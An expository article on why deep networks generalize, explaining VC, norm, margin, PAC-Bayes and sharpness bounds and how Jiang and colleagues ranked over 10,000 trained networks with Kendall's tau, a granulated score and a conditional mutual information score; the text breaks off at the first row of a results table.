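# Predicting the Generalization of Deep Networks as a Test of Theories of Generalization

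## The generalization gap and the theories that try to explain it

Generalization is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on data it was not trained on. Deep neural networks generalize well, but theorists do not agree on why. They have proposed dozens of explanations, many of which include a theorem and a measure that can be computed for a trained network. One way to test these explanations is to train many networks, compute each theory's measure for every network, and check whether it ranks them correctly by how well they generalize. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, on more than 10,000 networks, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019).

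Most of this work concerns image classification. A standard dataset, CIFAR-10, contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. A network gives each image ten scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce a loss, a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of training images.

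The *training error* is the fraction of training images that the finished network gets wrong, and the *test error* is the fraction it gets wrong among the held-back images. The theory assumes that all the images come independently from one source. Under that assumption the test error estimates the network's error on new data, and with 10,000 test images the estimate is good to about 1.6 percentage points at 99% confidence. The *generalization gap* is the difference

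$$\text{gap} = L(f) - \hat L(f),$$

where $L(f)$ is the error of network $f$ on new data from the same source and $\hat L(f)$ is its training error. A network with no training mistakes and a 14% error on new images has a gap of 14 points.

The gap is easy to measure on held-back images, but Nagarajan (2021) points out in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* that this measurement does not explain why the network generalizes. The only reason it gives for the network doing well on unseen data is that it did well on other unseen data. An explanation has to start from what was available during training and show why that was enough for the network to generalize.

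### The random-label experiment

The traditional concern is overfitting. A model flexible enough to fit any data can fit chance patterns in its training set and then perform poorly on new examples. The textbook remedies are to use fewer weights than training examples, penalize large weights, or stop training before the fit is perfect. Nagarajan notes that deep networks generalize well without any of these remedies.

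Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, turned this discomfort into an experiment. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might carry the label "truck", and trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings. There was nothing to learn. The networks fitted the labels all the same:

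| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

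All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network still matched 95.20% of the random labels, again with no tuning.

The two Inception runs use the same architecture, number of weights, training procedure and images, yet the gap is about 14 points in one run and 90 in the other. None of these shared factors can explain the difference, and neither can the ability to fit, which the runs also share. Fitting also takes relatively few weights. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights that can fit any labeling of $n$ examples described by $d$ numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

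Explicit penalties on complexity (regularizers) do not make the traditional explanation work either. Weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, and random cropping of the images together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so the network already generalized well without them. With its regularizers on, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels. AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

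Networks like these are *overparameterized*, meaning they can fit far more labelings than the training data can distinguish between. Five years later, the same researchers reissued the study with "Still" added to the title, as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021). In August 2026, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, described the puzzle as still open and objected that many newer explanations appeal to the "simplicity" of the network that training finds without a theorem connecting that simplicity to generalization.

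### Capacity and VC dimension

The oldest account has a theorem, which needs a notion of capacity because training chooses a network using the same images on which its training error is measured. If a classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its error on 50,000 random images will lie within about 0.7 percentage points of its true error, with 99% confidence, by the same arithmetic that pollsters use. This guarantee doesn't apply to a trained network's error on its own training set. Every classifier looks much better than it is on a few unlucky samples, and training may well pick a classifier for which the training set is one of them.

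The classical solution, *uniform convergence*, requires the sample to be representative for every classifier in the class at once, so that whichever one training picks is covered. For a finite class, the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of classifiers, so with a million candidates the 0.7 points grow to only 1.4. But a network's weights vary continuously, so its class is infinite and some other count must replace the number of classifiers.

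That count is the *VC dimension*, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis: the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three well-placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. The resulting *generalization bound*, a theorem stating that with high probability the error on new data is below a computable quantity, has the form

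$$L(f) \;\le\; \hat L(f) + C\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is now the VC dimension, $n$ the number of training examples, $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure and $C$ a constant. (This is the version for two classes; more classes make it worse.) On this account the size of the class drives the gap. For neural networks the known upper bounds on $d$ grow with the number of weights and the number of layers.

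Now put in numbers. Take 50,000 images and a VC dimension of one million, a plausible order of magnitude for the networks in the table. Then

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{50{,}000}} = \sqrt{20} \approx 4.5 .$$

Even with $C=1$, the theorem guarantees only that the network's error on new images is below 450%. This bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than random guessing, which has an error of 90% on ten equally common classes. Bringing the square root down to 0.1 would take 100 million images. $C$ is also larger than 1 in practice. Jiang and colleagues worked out the constants for convolutional networks (the usual kind for images, which slide small filters across the picture) and got a factor of 4,000 times the number of classes.

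Better constants would not fix this account. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) calls any analysis that only counts labelings "doomed", because such an analysis cannot distinguish a class that can produce every labeling of the training set from the class of all functions. Rademacher complexity, a refinement that measures how well a class can match random labels on the actual training images, has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues had more or less measured it and found it close to its maximum.

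### Norms and margins

The two Inception runs did end with different weights, and norm-based accounts start from that difference. They follow an older result for linear classifiers, in which the gap is at most roughly $\sqrt{\lVert w\rVert^2/n}$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, so a classifier with infinitely many weights can still generalize if the vector's length is small.

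For this to mean anything, small weights have to be compared with something, and the natural yardstick is the *margin*: the score a network gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other class,

$$\gamma(x) = f(x)_y - \max_{j\ne y} f(x)_j .$$

If a network gives a picture of a ship a score of 7 for "ship", 4 for "truck", and less for everything else, the picture's margin is 3. When the margin is wide, the network could change a little without changing its answer. In their proof, Bartlett and colleagues count how many networks a list must contain so that every network in the class has a close neighbor on it. With wide margins, the neighbors can be farther away, so the list can be shorter.

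Margins alone are useless, however. Multiply the last layer's weights by ten and every margin grows tenfold, while no answer changes. One has to divide out the scale, and Bartlett and colleagues do it with the *spectral norm* of each layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. The product of these norms over all layers limits how fast the whole network's output can change when its input changes. With $A_i$ for the weight matrix of layer $i$, and for the common kind of unit that passes positive values on and turns negative ones to zero (ReLU), their *spectral complexity* is

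$$R = \left(\prod_{i}\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i}\frac{\lVert A_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\lVert A_i\rVert_\sigma^{2/3}}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\sigma$ is the spectral norm, $M_i$ is a reference matrix chosen in advance (often zero), and $\lVert A_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the rows of $A_i-M_i$. The theorem then holds for every margin $\gamma>0$ at once:

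$$L(f)\;\le\;\hat L_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\lVert X\rVert\,R}{\gamma\, n}\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\hat L_\gamma$ is the fraction of training images with a margin of $\gamma$ or less, $W$ is the width of the widest layer, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The overall size of the training inputs, $\lVert X\rVert$, grows like $\sqrt n$, so the main term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The gap depends mainly on $R/\gamma$, the complexity per unit of margin.

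Some evidence supported this from the start. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins were much the same for both, but after division by $R$ the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, as the theory requires. The product of spectral norms alone tracked the generalization gap until late in training, when the gap leveled off but the product kept growing. Dividing by the margin removed that growth. However, the experiment used only one architecture, and comparing random with true labels is a very crude test. The bound is also weak as a guarantee, because the product can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product is about 1,000 for ten layers and about a million for twenty.

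Other norms follow the same plan. *Distance from initialization* replaces the size of the weights with how far training moved them,

$$\sum_i \lVert W_i - W_i^0\rVert_F^2 ,$$

the sum of squared changes over all weights, where $W_i^0$ holds the random starting values of layer $i$. The thought is that if SGD only ever reaches networks near its starting point, then the class that matters is that neighborhood, which is much smaller than the set of all networks with the same architecture.

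The *path norm* instead sums, over all paths from an input to an output, the product of squared weights along the path. For example, a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, with weights 2 and 3 along the first path and 1 and 1 along the second, has a path norm of $2^2\cdot3^2+1^2\cdot1^2=37$. If the hidden units are ReLUs, doubling the 2 and halving the 3 changes neither the network's function nor its path norm, but raises the sum of squared weights from 15 to 20.25. To avoid enumerating paths, Jiang and colleagues square every weight, feed in an image made entirely of ones, and add up the outputs.

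### PAC-Bayes and sharpness

PAC-Bayes bounds ask a different question: how much did the weights have to learn from the data? They apply to a network with random weights. Before training, one fixes a probability distribution $P$ over weights, the prior. After training, one picks a second distribution $Q$, typically the trained weights plus some noise. The bound in the version that Jiang and colleagues use is

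$$\mathbb E_{Q}[L]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{Q}[\hat L]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}} .$$

The two expectations are average errors over networks drawn from $Q$. The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, in nats if the logarithms are natural. Because $P$ is chosen without any data, a $Q$ close to $P$ cannot depend much on the quirks of the training set, so the gap must be small.

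Suppose the divergence is 5,000 nats. With 50,000 images and $\delta=0.01$, the logarithm adds only about 15, and

$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}000+15}{2\times 49{,}999}}\approx 0.22 .$$

If the noisy network gets 10% of its training images wrong, its error on new images is below about 32%. That is a real guarantee. The catch is getting to 5,000. Let $P$ be Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ around the starting weights $w_0$, and $Q$ the same noise around the trained weights $w$. The divergence is then

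$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\frac{\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which equals 5,000 when training has moved the weights by a distance of $100\sigma$. In a network with 1.65 million weights, the noise itself has a typical length of about $1{,}280\sigma$. So the network would have to keep classifying well under a random shove nearly thirteen times as long as everything training did to it. Ordinary networks rarely tolerate that, although in 2017 Dziugaite and Roy did obtain non-vacuous bounds by optimizing $Q$ directly.

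In this formula, a network that tolerates more noise at a given distance from its starting weights has a smaller divergence and a better bound. This connects PAC-Bayes to *sharpness*, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues proposed, based on experiments, that networks in flat regions of the loss generalize better than networks in sharp ones. They measured sharpness by the worst small change, while PAC-Bayes averages over random changes.

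Jiang and colleagues connect the two as follows. Let $\alpha$ be the largest number such that no perturbation which changes each weight by at most $\alpha$ pushes the training error above 10%. A sharp network has a small $\alpha$. Gaussian noise rarely strays far in any one coordinate: with high probability, all $p$ weights stay within $\alpha=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2p/\delta)}$ of their trained values, or about $6.3\sigma$ for 1.65 million weights. Within that box the average error cannot exceed the worst error. Solving for $\sigma$ and substituting turns the divergence into

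$$\frac{\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2\,\ln(2p/\delta)}{\alpha^2},$$

and the sharpness $1/\alpha^2$ now sits where the inverse noise level was. The worst case is a harsher standard than the average, so this bound is always the looser of the two.

A weakness of sharpness is that, as in the path-norm example, scaling weights up in one layer and down in the next changes how much a fixed perturbation degrades performance, even though the function stays the same. Jiang and colleagues therefore also use a version in which each weight can move only in proportion to its size. They write the largest tolerable proportion as $\alpha'$ and measure sharpness as $1/\alpha'^2$.

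### From a bound to a measure

All of these theorems compare the error on new data with the training error plus a penalty. Jiang and colleagues put them into a common form,

$$L\;\le\;\hat L+\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{n}},$$

and read off $\mu$. When all the networks train on the same number of images, $\mu$ is the only part of the penalty that can differ from one network to the next. A *generalization measure* is any number of this sort, computed without test data, that is meant to rise with the generalization gap. It need not come from a bound at all (sharpness originally did not).

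The full $\mu$ usually carries a good deal of baggage. The spectral bound for convolutional networks, for instance, contains the number 84, the size of the largest input, and a sum over filter sizes and layer widths. Some of that is probably an artifact of the proof. So Jiang and colleagues also compute a stripped version that keeps only the main terms,

$$\mu_{\text{spectral}}=\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\prod_i\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2\;\sum_j\frac{\lVert W_j-W_j^0\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_j\rVert_2^2},$$

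where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is again the spectral norm. For $\gamma$ they take the tenth percentile of the margins on the training set, because the minimum would hang on a single odd image. The same treatment reduces the VC bound to a plain count of weights, and the PAC-Bayes bound to $\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2/4\sigma^2$ plus a logarithm, or even to $1/\sigma^2$ alone.

Computing such a number requires only the trained network and its training data. The spectral measure can be simplified further to the squared product of the spectral norms divided by the squared margin. Suppose two networks have the same two-layer design. One has spectral norms of 2 and 3 and a margin of 6, which gives $36/36=1$. The other has norms of 2 and 4 and a margin of 4, which gives $64/16=4$. The measure therefore predicts a larger gap for the second network. Dropping the constant factor of 84 doesn't affect this order,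 because it would multiply both numbers equally. Dropping the sum over layer widths can change the order when networks differ in width or depth, and researchers disagree about whether a measure simplified in this way still represents its theorem.

This effort is needed because the sizes of two bounds don't show which theory is better when both bounds are vacuous, and Jiang and colleagues judged in 2019 that almost all existing bounds were vacuous on current deep learning tasks. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a guarantee that it is below 4.5 and a guarantee that it is below 4,500 both hold for every classifier, including one that gives the same answer for every input. The thousandfold difference between the two bounds may reflect a real difference in insight, or it may reflect a careless constant in the second proof.

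## The view that ranking trained networks is a fair common test

Careless constants in a bound don't affect a ranking. Suppose one theorem bounds the errors of two networks by 450% and 900%, and another bounds them by 45,000% and 90,000%. Neither guarantees anything, but both suggest that the second network generalizes worse, which anyone with test images can check. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) had already pointed out that any monotone transformation of a measure, such as doubling it or taking its logarithm, gives an equivalent notion of complexity. The paper called what remains a "very crude yardstick", good enough for trends but not for quantities.

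The organizers of a competition at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine learning conference, argued for ranking as a common test. Contestants wrote programs that compute a generalization measure from a trained network and its training data. In the competition's description, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) argue that a vacuous bound can "still be informative" as long as it helps to compare models. They hoped to compare the field's many theories fairly by running every program on the same hidden networks under the same scoring rule. Contestants would also need less computing power, because they would not have to train the networks themselves, a step that had kept out researchers with few computing resources. A leaderboard updated daily would soon show theorists whether a new idea ranked networks any better than the old ones. The organizers included Dziugaite and Roy,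 who had obtained the non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds of 2017, so the project had the support of researchers who still saw value in proving theorems.

### Small tests by the measures' own proposers

Part of the motivation was dissatisfaction with earlier tests. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues complained that researchers usually evaluated generalization measures on only a few models, often on toy problems.

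The original evidence for sharpness is an example. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six combinations of network and dataset, each five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches containing a tenth of the training data. In all six cases, the large batches gave worse test accuracy and produced networks between 9 and 220 times as sharp as the small batches did. For a shallow convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the large batches lowered average test accuracy from 80.0% to 77.3% and raised sharpness from 29 to 707.

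That result is clean, but only the batch size changed within each of the six cases. Large batches might make networks sharp and separately make them generalize worse. Sharpness would then track the generalization gap perfectly in this experiment without contributing to it. The experiment also can't show whether sharpness is a better predictor than, say, the path norm, because Keskar and colleagues did not compute the path norm on these networks.

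Neyshabur and colleagues came closer to a common test in 2017. They checked several norms and sharpness against three known facts: networks trained on true labels generalize better than networks trained on random ones, wider networks often generalize better than narrow ones, and the optimization method affects generalization even when every method reaches zero training error. But Jiang and colleagues distrust comparisons that rely on random labels, because random labels change the dataset artificially. A measure might distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels and still fail to distinguish two networks that a practitioner would consider using.

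### The margin study of 2018

Yiding Jiang, the first author of the 2019 study and lead organizer of the competition, had already worked on a larger test with Krishnan and other colleagues. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), they trained 756 networks and tried to predict the size of each network's generalization gap, which is harder than ranking the gaps.

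Their predictor used margins, but not the ones in the spectral bound. The margin there is a difference between two scores. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues wanted a distance: how far would one have to move an image before the correct class and its strongest rival tied? Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network in reasonable time, so they approximated it by dividing the difference in scores by the rate at which it changes,

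$$d(x^l)=\frac{f_i(x^l)-f_j(x^l)}{\lVert\nabla f_i(x^l)-\nabla f_j(x^l)\rVert_2},$$

where $i$ is the correct class, $j$ is the rival and $x^l$ is the image as represented at layer $l$. Take the picture of a ship that scored 7 for "ship" and 4 for "truck". If a step of length one in the most effective direction changes the lead of 3 by 6, a tie is about half a unit away. The same formula works at a hidden layer, where the "image" is the list of numbers which that layer passes on.

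These distances have the same rescaling problem as sharpness. To correct for this, the study divided each distance by the overall spread of the layer's outputs. For the input and each of three hidden layers, it then summarized the distances over all correctly classified training images with the five statistics shown in a box plot, giving 20 numbers per network. A linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers predicted the gap.

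On networks left out of the regression, the fit accounted for 90% of the variance in the generalization gap among 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. It accounted for 81% among 216 residual networks (which have connections that skip over layers) on the same dataset, and 96% among 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Five statistics of the spectrally normalized output margins reached 70% on the first set. The first regression had an advantage because it used twenty numbers instead of five, but the best four of the twenty still reached 88%.

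The study says in a footnote that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the theorists, because they designed their bounds as provable upper limits and not as estimates with a low expected error. It says the bounds were still the reasonable baseline, because recent work on the gap had produced upper bounds. Jiang (2019) was blunter in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Neural Networks*, a post announcing the public release of the 756 networks, writing that existing bounds overestimate the gap so greatly that they are "uninformative as to why some models generalize so well".

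In their larger study, Jiang and colleagues identified three weaknesses in the margin study. Depth did not vary within any of the three sets of networks, the networks could have very different training errors, and the predictor contained coefficients that had to be learned from the networks themselves.

The second fault matters more than it may seem. Small gaps are hard to produce in ordinary training, so the margin study had created some of them with large weight penalties that stopped networks from fitting the training data. A network that has learned almost nothing makes about as many mistakes on its training images as on new ones, so its gap is tiny and can be predicted from any quantity that reflects the training error. For a test of theories, though, the third fault is the worst. No theory of generalization specifies how much weight to give the upper quartile of the margins at the third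 hidden layer. The regression fitted those weights to the gaps of other, similar networks, so its success is hard to credit to a theory.

### Why correlation and not tightness or training

Jiang and colleagues considered two other ways of comparing theories before they settled on correlation.

One alternative was to prefer the theory with the tightest bound. The researchers agree that a proof is very useful for establishing that a measure controls the error. But almost all the bounds were vacuous, and a proof that the error is below 450% is no evidence about why it is 14%. They could not optimize the bounds as Dziugaite and Roy had done, because doing so separately for each of thousands of networks would have taken too much computing. This objection to judging theories by tightness therefore gets weaker as the theorems improve or the computing budget grows.

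The other way to test a measure was to use it as a regularizer, adding it to the loss and seeing whether generalization improves. An intervention like this might give better evidence than a correlation, but Jiang and colleagues saw two problems. The extra term could make the loss so much harder to minimize that training fails to reduce the measure, and then the experiment wouldn't test the theory. Or the training method might already keep the measure small without any penalty, an effect known as implicit regularization. Adding the penalty would then change nothing even if the theory were right, and researchers can't switch off the implicit effect to run a proper control.

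Both problems concern cases where the penalty fails to improve generalization. An improvement would still be some evidence for the measure, although the penalty might have helped by changing the course of training in some other way. But a test that can't provide evidence against a measure is not much use for choosing among 40 of them.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that correlation can also mislead. They therefore controlled the experiment as tightly as they could, both in how they trained the networks and in how they scored the rankings.

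### The 2,187 networks

They varied seven *hyperparameters*, the settings that a researcher fixes before training, and gave each of them three values.

| Hyperparameter | What it sets | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Number of blocks, each with three convolutional layers | 2, 4, 8 |
| Width | Number of filters per layer | 192, 384, 768 |
| Batch size | Images used for each training step | 32, 64, 128 |
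| Dropout | Probability of switching a unit off during a training step | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Weight decay | Strength of the pull toward zero | 0, 0.0001, 0.0005 (0.0003 with RMSProp) |
| Optimizer | Rule for turning gradients into steps | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
| Learning rate | Size of the steps | 0.1, 0.032, 0.01 for SGD; 0.001, 0.00032, 0.0001 for the other two |

Every combination occurs once, which gives $3^7=2{,}187$ networks on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment five times and ran it once on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, bringing the total above 10,000 networks.

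The study stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss on the training data reached 0.01. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 99%. The study discarded the fewer than 5% of networks that never reached this loss. The remaining networks had nearly the same training error but widely different generalization gaps, which corrects the second fault of the margin study.

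If every network trained for the same number of steps instead of following this stopping rule, those that learn faster would fit the training data more closely, and the training loss alone would predict much of the gap. Some of this effect remained even with the rule. Checking the loss on all 50,000 images after every step would have taken too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues estimated it from 100 random batches. The final losses therefore varied slightly around 0.01, and this variation still correlated a little with the gap.

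The same concern led them to leave out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of the images. Networks trained that way generalize better, but they often can't reach a loss of 0.01. A measure that merely reflected the training loss could then distinguish the networks that used augmentation, and would appear to predict their smaller gaps. Because augmentation is left out, the test doesn't cover one of the most useful techniques in image classification.

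All of the networks used batch normalization, which standardizes each layer's outputs during training, because many would not have reached the target loss without it. Jiang and colleagues folded this normalization into the weights before computing any measure. Otherwise, changing the scale of the weights could have changed a measure such as sharpness without changing the network's function.

### Kendall's τ

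The simplest score is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation from 1938. Take every pair of networks and ask whether the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap. With $N$ networks, measures $\mu_a$ and gaps $g_a$,

$$\tau=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\operatorname{sign}(\mu_a-\mu_b)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_a-g_b).$$

A correctly ordered pair counts as $+1$, a wrongly ordered pair as $-1$, and a tie as 0. So without ties, τ is the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for an exactly reversed one, and around 0 for a measure unrelated to the gap. The 2,187 networks form about 2.4 million pairs.

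Four networks are enough to show what can go wrong:

| Network | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, low learning rate | 20 | 3 |
| Shallow, high learning rate | 18 | 4 |
| Deep, low learning rate | 12 | 1 |
| Deep, high learning rate | 10 | 2 |

There are six pairs. Four of them match a shallow network with a deep one, and the measure gets all four right. The other two match networks of equal depth, and it gets both wrong, because the higher learning rate shrinks the gap but raises the measure. So

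$$\tau=\frac{4-2}{6}\approx 0.33.$$

The measure separates shallow networks from deep ones but gets the effect of the learning rate exactly backwards. Anyone who saw only this number would wrongly conclude that the measure is a moderately good predictor.

### The granulated score Ψ

Jiang and colleagues therefore introduced a second score, Ψ, the granulated Kendall coefficient. It compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. For hyperparameter $i$, sort the networks into groups that agree on all the other settings, compute τ inside each group, and average over the $m_i$ groups:

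$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{\text{groups}}\tau(\text{group}),\qquad \Psi=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i .$$

The second average runs over the $n$ hyperparameters, so that each of them counts equally.

In the example, the learning rate varies within two groups, the shallow pair and the deep pair. The measure ranks both pairs in the wrong order, so $\psi_{\text{rate}}=-1$. Depth varies within two groups, one at each learning rate, and the measure ranks both correctly, so $\psi_{\text{depth}}=+1$. The average is $\Psi=0$.

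Jiang and colleagues give a similar case from their own experiment, a hypothetical measure that reflects depth perfectly and is random among networks of equal depth. On their networks it would get a τ of 0.362, higher than most of the measures they tested, but a Ψ of only 0.11. With three depths, about two thirds of all pairs differ in depth, and the remaining third contributes nothing to τ on average. A τ of 0.362 then means that the measure orders about 77% of the pairs with different depths correctly, which is quite respectable for a measure that only requires counting layers. For Ψ, depth is one of seven hyperparameters, so even a perfect result on it can add no more than $1/7\approx0.14$.

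Ψ leaves out most pairs of networks because it compares only those that differ in a single hyperparameter. Each hyperparameter gives 729 groups of three networks, with three pairs in each group. Over all seven hyperparameters that makes 15,309 pairs, well under 1% of the 2.4 million. A measure can therefore have a high Ψ and still do poorly when several settings change together, as when comparing a wide network trained with Adam to a narrow one trained with SGD. This is one reason Jiang and colleagues report both scores.

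Equal weighting of the seven settings also limits how fair the common test can be. A count of weights doesn't change with the learning rate, the batch size or the dropout probability, so two networks that differ only in one of these tie and score zero. Only depth and width can add to the measure's score, so its Ψ cannot exceed $2/7\approx0.29$ even if it ranks networks correctly whenever depth or width varies. One can reasonably argue that a theory that doesn't account for the other five settings deserves a low score, since they do affect generalization. But the scoring rule builds in that judgment about what a theory of generalization should cover.

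Researchers still use Ψ. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, applied it to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on corrupted or perturbed versions of the test images. They too avoid a single correlation over all networks, because a few large changes in architecture or training can dominate it.

### The conditional mutual information score

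The third score determined the winner of the competition. It comes from information theory and measures how much the ordering by $\mu$ reveals about the ordering by gap once some of the hyperparameters are known. For a pair of networks, let $V_g$ be $+1$ if the first has the larger gap and $-1$ if the second does, and define $V_\mu$ in the same way using $\mu$.

1. Choose a set $O$ of hyperparameters to hold fixed. It may be empty, and in practice contains at most a few; the 2019 study stopped at two.
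2. Sort the networks into groups that agree on everything in $O$. With two learning rates and two depths, fixing both gives four groups.
3. Within each group, count how often each combination of $V_\mu$ and $V_g$ occurs among the pairs. Turn the counts into probabilities and compute the mutual information
$$I=\sum_{V_\mu,V_g}p(V_\mu,V_g)\log\frac{p(V_\mu,V_g)}{p(V_\mu)\,p(V_g)} .$$
4. Average $I$ over the groups and divide by the average uncertainty (entropy) of $V_g$ in those groups. The result lies between 0, for no information, and 1, for complete information.
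5. Repeat this for every allowed choice of $O$ and keep the lowest result.

The last step makes the score demanding. The measure that reflects only depth gets zero, because it provides no further information once depth is fixed. The procedure adapts an algorithm by Verma and Pearl for inferring causes from data, which keeps a link between two variables only if no set of other variables makes them independent. Fixing all seven hyperparameters at once is impossible here, since each group would then contain a single network, leaving no pairs to compare. Whether any such score can reveal causes is a separate dispute, and Jiang and colleagues described Ψ as only a "small step" in that direction.

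For the same four networks, the measure orders two thirds of the pairs correctly when nothing is fixed. This removes 0.08 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about which network has the larger gap, so the result is 0.08. With the learning rate fixed, the measure orders every pair correctly and the result is 1. With depth fixed, it orders every pair wrongly, but the result is still 1, because an ordering that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. The final score is the lowest of the three, 0.08.

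The score ignores the direction of a correlation. One contestant, charlesmartin14 (2020), reported on the competition's forum, in *explain the baseline behavior*, that training accuracy beat the organizers' own sharpness program on the public networks, by 7.6 to 5.5 on a scale of 100, even though the ordinary rank correlations for training accuracy were mostly negative. Yiding Jiang replied that the score considers only how much information a measure contains about generalization. He used the example of the depth-only measure to defend the score against τ, and called the score "an extremely harsh metric".

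In a prediction contest, it is defensible for the score to ignore whether a measure $\mu$ rises or falls with the generalization gap, since anyone can flip the measure's sign. Ignoring the direction is odd when the aim is to test theories. A generalization bound implies that a larger $\mu$ permits a larger gap, so if networks with a larger $\mu$ consistently have smaller gaps, that is hardly a success for the theory behind the bound. Ψ is the better score for testing theories because it penalizes a reversed ordering.

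### The noisy oracle

These scores mean little without something to compare them with. Whether a Ψ of 0.4 is good depends partly on how close the networks' generalization gaps are to one another, because nearly equal gaps are hard to rank and their order may be due to chance in training.

Jiang and colleagues built a baseline that they call an oracle. It takes the true gap of each network, measured on test data, and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$:

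$$\mu_{\text{oracle}}=g+\mathcal N(0,\epsilon^2).$$

The oracle ranks networks perfectly when there is no noise, but as noise increases it misorders networks with similar gaps. In the four-network example, noise of 2 points gives it a 76% chance of ordering the gaps of 20 and 18 correctly, and a 98% chance for 18 and 12. The expected τ is 0.83 and the expected Ψ is 0.76. Ψ is lower because half of its weight falls on the learning rate, where the gaps differ by only 2 points.

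On the real networks the baseline is much lower:

| Noise in the oracle | τ | Ψ | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |
| 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

A measure with a Ψ near 0.49 therefore does about as well as an oracle that reports the true generalization gap with about 2 points of noise, which is much better than 0.49 sounds on a scale that ends at 1. Some hyperparameters are also harder than others. With 2 points of noise, the oracle scores 0.717 on depth but only 0.360 on width, because changing the width alone moves the gap much less, so a $\psi$ of 0.3 would be poor for depth but good for width.

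The competition's organizers planned to use the VC dimension as their weak baseline and an oracle as their strong one, and expected few entries to beat the oracle. They could not release the oracle as a working program because it needs the test results, which contestants were not supposed to have. When a contestant asked where it was (zhanyu, 2020, *About the weak and strong baselines*), Yiding Jiang replied that an oracle with uniform noise of plus or minus 1 percent scored around 60 on the public networks, compared with 5.5 for the sharpness program.

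## What the first large test found about each theory

None of the more than 40 measures ranked all 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks as well as the oracle with 2 points of noise. The best, a version of sharpness, ordered about 74% of the pairs correctly, compared with 86% for the oracle. Several well-known measures did worse than chance. In the table of Jiang and colleagues' main results, the "depth" and "dropout" columns give $\psi$, the score among networks that differ only in that setting.

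| Measure | τ | Ψ | Depth | Dropout | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 | −0.909 | 0 | Orders depths backwards |
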